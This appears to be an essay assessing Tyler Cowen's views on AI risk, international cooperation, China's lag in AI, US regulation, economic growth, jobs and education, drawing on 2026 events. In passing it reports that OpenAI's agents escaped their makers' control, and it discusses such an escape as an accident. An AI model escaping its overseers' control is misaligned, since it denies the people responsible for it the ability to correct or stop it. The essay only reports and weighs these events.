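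|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 10 | 10 |
| This state builds, its rival halts | 15 | 9 |
| This state halts, its rival builds | 4 | 2.4 |
| Both build | 8 | 4.8 |

Without the risk, a state does better by building whatever its rival does. It gets 15 instead of 10 if the rival halts, and 8 instead of 4 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build and get 8, although each would get 10 if both halted. With the risk, a state should still build if its rival builds, so Cowen is right that a country shouldn't stop alone. But if the rival halts, a state now gets 10 by halting and only 9 by building. Each state would then keep to a joint halt out of self-interest, as long as it could check that the other was doing so.

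With these numbers, the change comes when the risk passes one third. Cowen's argument therefore depends on the probability of disaster after all, or at least on leaders' estimates of it. If they think it is small, they stay in the dilemma. Persuading them that it is large would make a halt easier to arrange, so the worriers' arguments have a practical use that Cowen overlooks.

Rivalry between states may lead people to build a dangerous AI even if they would rather not, but that is no reason to think they will survive it. Cowen came close to admitting this when he said that his perspective might in some ways be more pessimistic than the doomers'.

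### Is cooperation possible?

Patel ended by asking what would have to be different for Cowen to treat AI as the main thing to think about in this period. Cowen said it already was one of the main things. He said he might hold very different views if he thought international cooperation were "very possible", or if no other country could make progress on AI. Both seemed unlikely to him.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies provided some evidence on cooperation by publishing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request that the US government help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324. The signatories included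 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

According to Axios, the signatories said that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Cowen sees the same problem, but the signatories want governments to respond by preparing a way to stop together.

On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated mechanism for a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording of the letter. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he had also talked with the White House about building the tools now so that the government could use them later. On the day of the letter, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for something closer to the opposite, giving "personal superintelligence" to as many people as possible to guard against control by a few companies and governments.

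So far this is cooperation among people at American companies, who want their government to seek an international effort. It is more than Cowen might have expected in 2024, but it doesn't show that China would agree or that either side could verify a deal. At about the same time, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. Cowen's condition has not been met, though it looks less remote than it did.

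He has also favored cooperation with rivals when the danger was an accident. He told Schneider that to prevent a third world war, the United States should improve the early-warning systems of unfriendly countries so that they don't fire nuclear missiles by mistake. An AI that escapes its makers' control would be an accident of that kind, and a rival would gain nothing from it.

Cowen tried to improve relations with China by writing a book that explained America to Chinese readers, which he planned to publish only in China. The state publisher Xinhua gave him a contract and paid him in advance, but then Donald Trump's trade wars began, and the book never appeared.

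### How far behind is China?

On ChinaTalk, Cowen said that some people he considered credible had told him China led in surveillance and in managing drone swarms, while others had told him the United States led in virtually everything else. He expected China to keep its lead in surveillance because it has more people and records more of what they do, but he considered its failure to attract the best immigrants a big handicap. He also said that AI was spreading much faster than he would have predicted a few years earlier.

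It has kept spreading. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag of models whose weights anyone can download by counting the days since a closed, publicly available model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months.

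Kimi did even better on another index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted in October that it scored 55, two points above the leading Google and OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Raschka's figure leaves out models that laboratories have not released, so the real American lead may be longer.

Other countries can clearly make progress, so Cowen has no reason here to change his mind about a halt. But the same numbers weaken his case for American dominance, because a country that leads by three or four months can't dictate rules to the one behind it and has very little time to work on safety. The 2024 reviewer argued that dominance would also require keeping the weights of the strongest systems secret and monitoring who has large amounts of computing power, which is close to what many worriers ask for. If the United States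 can't stay far enough ahead to dominate, it will have to bargain with China, which requires the cooperation Cowen thinks unlikely.

Cowen also complained to Patel about "super smart" people who had misread China. When Beijing announced that AI systems must be safe and must not criticize the Communist Party, he said, they concluded that China wouldn't compete and that America could shut AI down. The reviewer, one of the people Cowen had in mind, protested that the actual claim was narrower. China was restricting its own companies, so some American regulation wouldn't necessarily give China the lead, and China might be willing to talk. Kimi's success counts against the view Cowen attacked but is consistent with the reviewer's, because a country can restrict what its chatbots say and still stay within a few months of the frontier.

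### The forecast about Washington

Patel asked how the US government would react as training runs reached $10 billion. Cowen predicted that it wouldn't "do much of anything" until an incident made headlines, and would then overreact. He compared this to the scandal around Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and said the incident might not be important in itself.

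Axios traces the government's change of course to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The news prompted the Trump administration to take on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

The administration's first formal step was an executive order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, wrote on 5 June that the order had the basic structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, describes a directive to halt their foreign use. Anthropic withdrew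 both models and restored them on 1 July. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was describing a "de facto" licensing system whose framework the administration had still not published.

Cowen was right about the general pattern of little action followed by a sudden intervention. But Mythos made headlines through its maker's announcement, not through a scandal as he had described. The announcement explains why Washington became involved, but not why it acted against these two models on that day. The escape of OpenAI's agents, the closest match to the incident Cowen described, became public more than five weeks after the export controls.

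It is harder to judge whether the government overreacted. It went from a voluntary framework to forcing two products off the market in about a week, then let them return after 19 days, which suggests haste. But a model that can break into widely used software is a serious reason to act, and a short interruption is acceptable if officials used it to check the safeguards. The reviewer had concluded from the forecast in 2024 that anyone who expects the government to overreact after an incident should want it to prepare moderate rules beforehand, which Cowen opposed.

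The episode is also relevant to Cowen's fear that leading in AI could make the US government worse. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Because the strongest models come from American companies, an American president can decide who may use them, and under this order few people outside the executive can influence that decision.

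## Cowen's case that institutions will slow AI

Cowen thinks AI will change the world more slowly than either the worriers or the enthusiasts expect. In January 2024, Patel asked him about scaling, which means making models stronger by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. Cowen said it would be weird if scaling just stopped working, but he doubted how much a smarter system could accomplish, and gave two reasons.

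One of Cowen's arguments is that much of reality may not be "legible", so more intelligence would not help explain it. General relativity describes gravity, quantum mechanics describes very small things, and physicists have tried for decades to unite them. Cowen suggested there may be no final layer where the two fit together, in which case nobody can train an AI to find it.

The other is that AI has to work alongside everything else. He said that beyond some point, having billions of copies probably won't matter, and progress will depend on how good the best system is and how well people fit it into their other systems. Those systems have bottlenecks, which are slow steps, such as law, regulation or habit, that limit the gain from speeding up the other steps.

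Patel replied that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but that economists have estimated how quickly this happens, so science should still speed up if the number of AI researchers grows faster than that. Cowen had come to distrust those estimates, because researchers' wages have risen and he considers wages the best measure of productivity. He was more worried that China, India and South Korea had brought so much scientific talent into the world economy without raising productivity growth. This is fair evidence that extra researchers don't guarantee faster growth, but it doesn't show that they add little, since growth might have been slower without them.

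Patel then argued that if the best system matters so much, gains at the very top should have large effects. He said Jews were 2 percent of the population or less in the 20th century but won 20 percent of the Nobel Prizes. Cowen thought AI might have an effect of about that size, like a hundred copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, which would be excellent but "not a science fiction novel". Patel replied that going from V-2 rockets to the moon in a couple of decades was a crazy pace of change. Cowen said he expected that pace, now that the great stagnation was over, with "a lot of chaos" along the way.

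The predicted return to the 20th century's pace is little reason to relax about existential risk, because that century also produced two world wars and the nuclear weapons that Cowen fears most.

### Mathematics and physics

Cowen later gave a more testable version of his doubt about physics in Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, where he said the scarce thing may be "important experimental data rather than smarts per se". He also expected AI to solve many of the Millennium problems, famous math questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, but he wasn't sure the answers would raise living standards much.

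Cowen sees the obstacle as turning an answer into something people can use, which takes testing, regulatory approval and public trust. He said sciences that need no experiments could go much further with smarter AI, but he doubted that simulation would replace experiments in most sciences within 20 or 30 years.

Physicists may have failed for decades to unite the two theories because they lack data, or because the world has no final layer to understand. If they lack data, a new experiment could help, and AI might help design it, but nothing will help if there is no final layer.

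Mathematics is a poor guide to which view is right, because a computer can check a proof line by line without any experiments. A theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics has to match measurements, and rival theories make different predictions mostly at energies far beyond the reach of any accelerator. Even an AI that solved every Millennium Prize problem might not find the right theory without new data.

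His claim about copies is weakest where a computer can check the results, because many copies can then try different approaches at once. In drug research, where somebody has to run a trial to test an idea, thousands of extra ideas may only lengthen the queue for trials.

### Why adoption is slow

Cowen's opinion of the models rose during 2025, but his forecast for the economy hardly changed. In April he told the cardiologist Eric Topol, on Topol's podcast Ground Truths, that OpenAI's o3 already counted as AGI and beat him at economics. He had written on his blog that AGI is "not much of a social event per se", because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly. In June he made the same two points on Exponential View, Azeem Azhar's podcast about technology. By then he had told Patel, in their fourth episode, that AI would not bring explosive growth.

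Medicine is his clearest example of a bottleneck. He told Topol that if AI makes drug discovery faster, clinical trials and the Food and Drug Administration become bigger obstacles. He still expected people working with AI to beat back nearly every fatal disease within 40 years. Doctors can also be a bottleneck. Topol mentioned six studies in which AI alone did better than doctors who had access to AI. Cowen said this was because doctors haven't been selected for knowing when to defer to someone or something else. He calls this quality meta-rationality and expects it to become much more valuable.

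On Odd Lots in November, he compared established companies to General Motors in the 1970s, which couldn't adapt to Toyota's better methods. He estimated that new organizations built around AI would need 20 years or more to transform the economy. Programming and quantitative finance are changing first because they have low fixed costs and get immediate feedback. Law firms worry that a court could subpoena the questions they send to an outside model, so he expected them to hold back until they can afford to run their own.

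In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen gave an example of what a rebuilt organization might look like. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had advertised for one person who would use AI agents to do the work of a whole think tank.

Cowen told Sana's Hellermark that the "massively inefficient" part of the US economy, including government, nonprofits and much of higher education and health care, is at least 40 percent of the total and perhaps 50. To support his estimate that AI adds half a percentage point to yearly growth, he pointed to the late 1990s, when better software and inventory management raised productivity growth by about that much. The size of the inefficient part doesn't by itself account for his estimate. If half the economy gained nothing, the other half would need to grow only one percentage point faster each year to produce that half-point gain, which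 is rather little for a technology that beats experts.

An economy that grows at 2.5 percent a year instead of 2 is only about 16 percent larger after 30 years, yet Cowen told Hellermark that by then he would feel he had lived in "two completely different worlds". Most of that change would have to come from things the statistics miss. When someone first cures a disease, he said, the price of the cure falls from infinity to a finite sum, and nobody knows how to put that into a growth rate. So his forecast of slow growth is compatible with very large changes in how people live. He was still predicting modest but real growth in July 2026, in TBPN's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Think America Should Ban Chinese AI Models* (2026).

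Cowen says the AI revolution has already arrived in software, but he calls it an open question how much productivity in the rest of the economy can rise as a result of better coding.

Even within software, other steps limit the gain from faster coding. Suppose a release takes ten days, four for writing code and six for planning, testing and review. If coding becomes twice as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes eight days, and the team can make 25 percent more of them. If coding took no time, the team could still make only 67 percent more.

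Managers can sometimes force a faster change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the firm didn't later reverse a larger share of them. This shows that an established company can change its routines quickly, although more code changes don't necessarily mean more finished products.

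The national figures can't settle the matter yet, because a boost of half a point is too small to pick out from one year's data. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reported growth in output per hour at the low end of its range over the past two years. Axios reported that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, but part of that growth came from investment in building AI rather than gains from using it. These figures do count against the view that models this capable would transform measured productivity at once.

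### Jobs and incomes

In EconTalk (2026), recorded on 24 February, Roberts asked whether AI would leave most people unemployed and very poor. Cowen said he didn't expect "anything like mass unemployment". His main reason was a version of Say's law, an old economic principle that whatever buyers pay for a product becomes income that the people who made, moved and sold it can spend. If AI produces many more goods, it also creates the incomes to buy them, and prices fall if necessary. Keynes had described an exception, in which people hoard money instead of spending it. Cowen found that implausible in a world full of fascinating new things to buy.

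Cowen named three areas where he expects more work. AI needs much more energy, and people will have to help supply it. It will suggest new drugs and medical devices that somebody has to test. Governments will need lawyers to write laws for AIs, because people won't let AIs write their own, even if the AIs would do it better. He added that new jobs are hard to foresee, since nobody early in the Industrial Revolution could have predicted podcasters.

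Say's law explains why total income keeps up with output, but not how that income is divided. Suppose a company sells $100 of goods and pays its workers $60. With AI, it sells $150 of goods and pays them $45. Total income has risen, but the workers are worse off unless prices fall by at least a quarter. International Business Times (December 2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, reported that pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of US domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI may not be the main cause, but the falling share is consistent with AI enriching owners more than workers.

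Cowen's job and growth forecasts also depend on each other. Much of the work he lists is at the bottlenecks, where people run trials and draft laws because AI can't or isn't allowed to. If institutions adapted faster than he expects, growth would be higher, but some of this work would disappear.

Roberts worried about taxi and truck drivers. Cowen replied that truckers also load cargo and deal with people, and that driverless systems may cost more than expected once they have to handle every possible problem. Fortune reported one such problem in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. Its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

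Cowen expects people near the top to lose the most. He imagined a consulting partner who earns $1.4 million a year and has to move to Houston for a $300,000 job at an energy company. Roberts objected that clients hire consultants more to talk with outsiders about their organization than to get solutions. Cowen agreed, but thought consulting firms could provide that with a third of their employees.

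The clearest evidence so far concerns people starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

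AI may not explain all of this. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). In September 2023, Cowen told William Blair that large technology companies were laying people off even before AI.

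These findings are consistent with Cowen's forecast of no mass unemployment, and his theory may explain why beginners are affected first. He told Hellermark that organizations find it as hard to tell a 40-year-old to relearn an entire job as to cut pay or lay people off. An employer can avoid that by hiring fewer beginners. Cowen did expect law firms to need fewer junior lawyers, but his Houston example focuses on people who already have careers.

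Some young people in elite fields already doubt they will get one. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

### Education and writing for AIs

Cowen told EconTalk that colleges should spend a third of course time teaching students to use AI. He doesn't think this would push out much else, because students can learn to question an AI about Homer's *Odyssey* while studying the poem. The main obstacle is that professors don't know how to teach AI use. He considers cheating an overrated problem. A college could have students write 2 or 3 percent of their work in a locked room and call in anyone whose other work is dramatically better.

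He also proposed letting students take one course from an AI. In a talk at the University of Austin, which offers about 30 classes a semester, he asked who wanted a class on Tudor England, and seven or eight people raised their hands. An AI would choose the readings and grade the quizzes, with a human coach to help. In a more radical version, the student would talk with one AI for a term, and a second AI would grade the conversation.

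Roberts is president of Shalem College in Israel, where first-year students read great books together in small groups. Some of them are reading the *Iliad* after coming back from war, and he doubted that talking to a machine could replace reading it with others who had also been to war. Cowen answered that a college could require groups for such courses and then see what students chose. That would show which courses students prefer, but the college would also have to test them to find out where they learn more.

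He recommends that young people take what the economist Luis Garicano calls "messy jobs", which combine many tasks, can't be reduced to a routine and involve a lot of face-to-face work. He has adjusted partly by writing for AIs. He told Patel that he wrote his last book, on the greatest economists, mostly for them, and that "You're an idiot if you're not writing for the AIs." He said they will shape how people see him later, which he called his immortality. He told Topol that repeating basic truths no longer adds anything, because the AIs already have them, while memoirs, anecdotes and secrets have become more valuable.

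Cowen has another complaint about the worriers, based on this belief. When Hellermark suggested that AIs might turn evil because they have read so much about evil AIs, Cowen compared this to parents who keep saying in the kitchen that their child may become Hitler. Most such children would turn out fine, he said, but the talk raises the risk. If he is right, companies have a reason to be careful about what they train on. His argument is a weaker reason to stop discussing the danger, since people can't prepare for something they don't discuss.

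### His biggest worry

Cowen told EconTalk that his biggest worry is that AI will change government unpredictably, possibly for the worse, and that bad government would then damage the economy. He added that worse politics was his biggest worry with or without AI. He said economists have decent models of prices and trade but little for politics beyond the median voter theorem, which holds that majority voting favors the voter in the middle. On AI, he said, "we don't even know what the median voter wants".

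He did describe some ways it could happen. Displaced consultants and lawyers have a lot of political influence, and he said that in a sense they run the Democratic Party. He had told Topol that AI would also make intellectuals look less impressive while other forces were already attacking elites. US agencies invite public comments on proposed rules, so AI could bury them in well-written but pointless comments. AI would then make a bottleneck worse, and Cowen's forecast of steady extra growth doesn't obviously allow for that.

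AI might also improve government. Cowen said he would vote for Claude or GPT over most current leaders, and that the real problem is whether people will listen to their advice. Roberts objected that governing involves trade-offs and has no single best answer to calculate. This is a good objection to letting AI decide, but a weaker one to using it as an adviser, since officials can ask what a policy would do and still choose whose losses matter more.

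The political worry also complicates his remark on Microsoft's WorkLab that unhappiness can be a sign of progress. He told Roberts that he had said something like it tongue in cheek, but that there was "some truth to that". People would also be unhappy if AI were making their lives worse, so their unhappiness doesn't show whether AI is bringing progress. And if angry voters choose worse governments, their unhappiness helps cause the harm he fears most.

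Cowen has no formal model of this danger either, and says good ones don't exist. But unlike some of the worriers, he gives no probability and doesn't ask for emergency powers.
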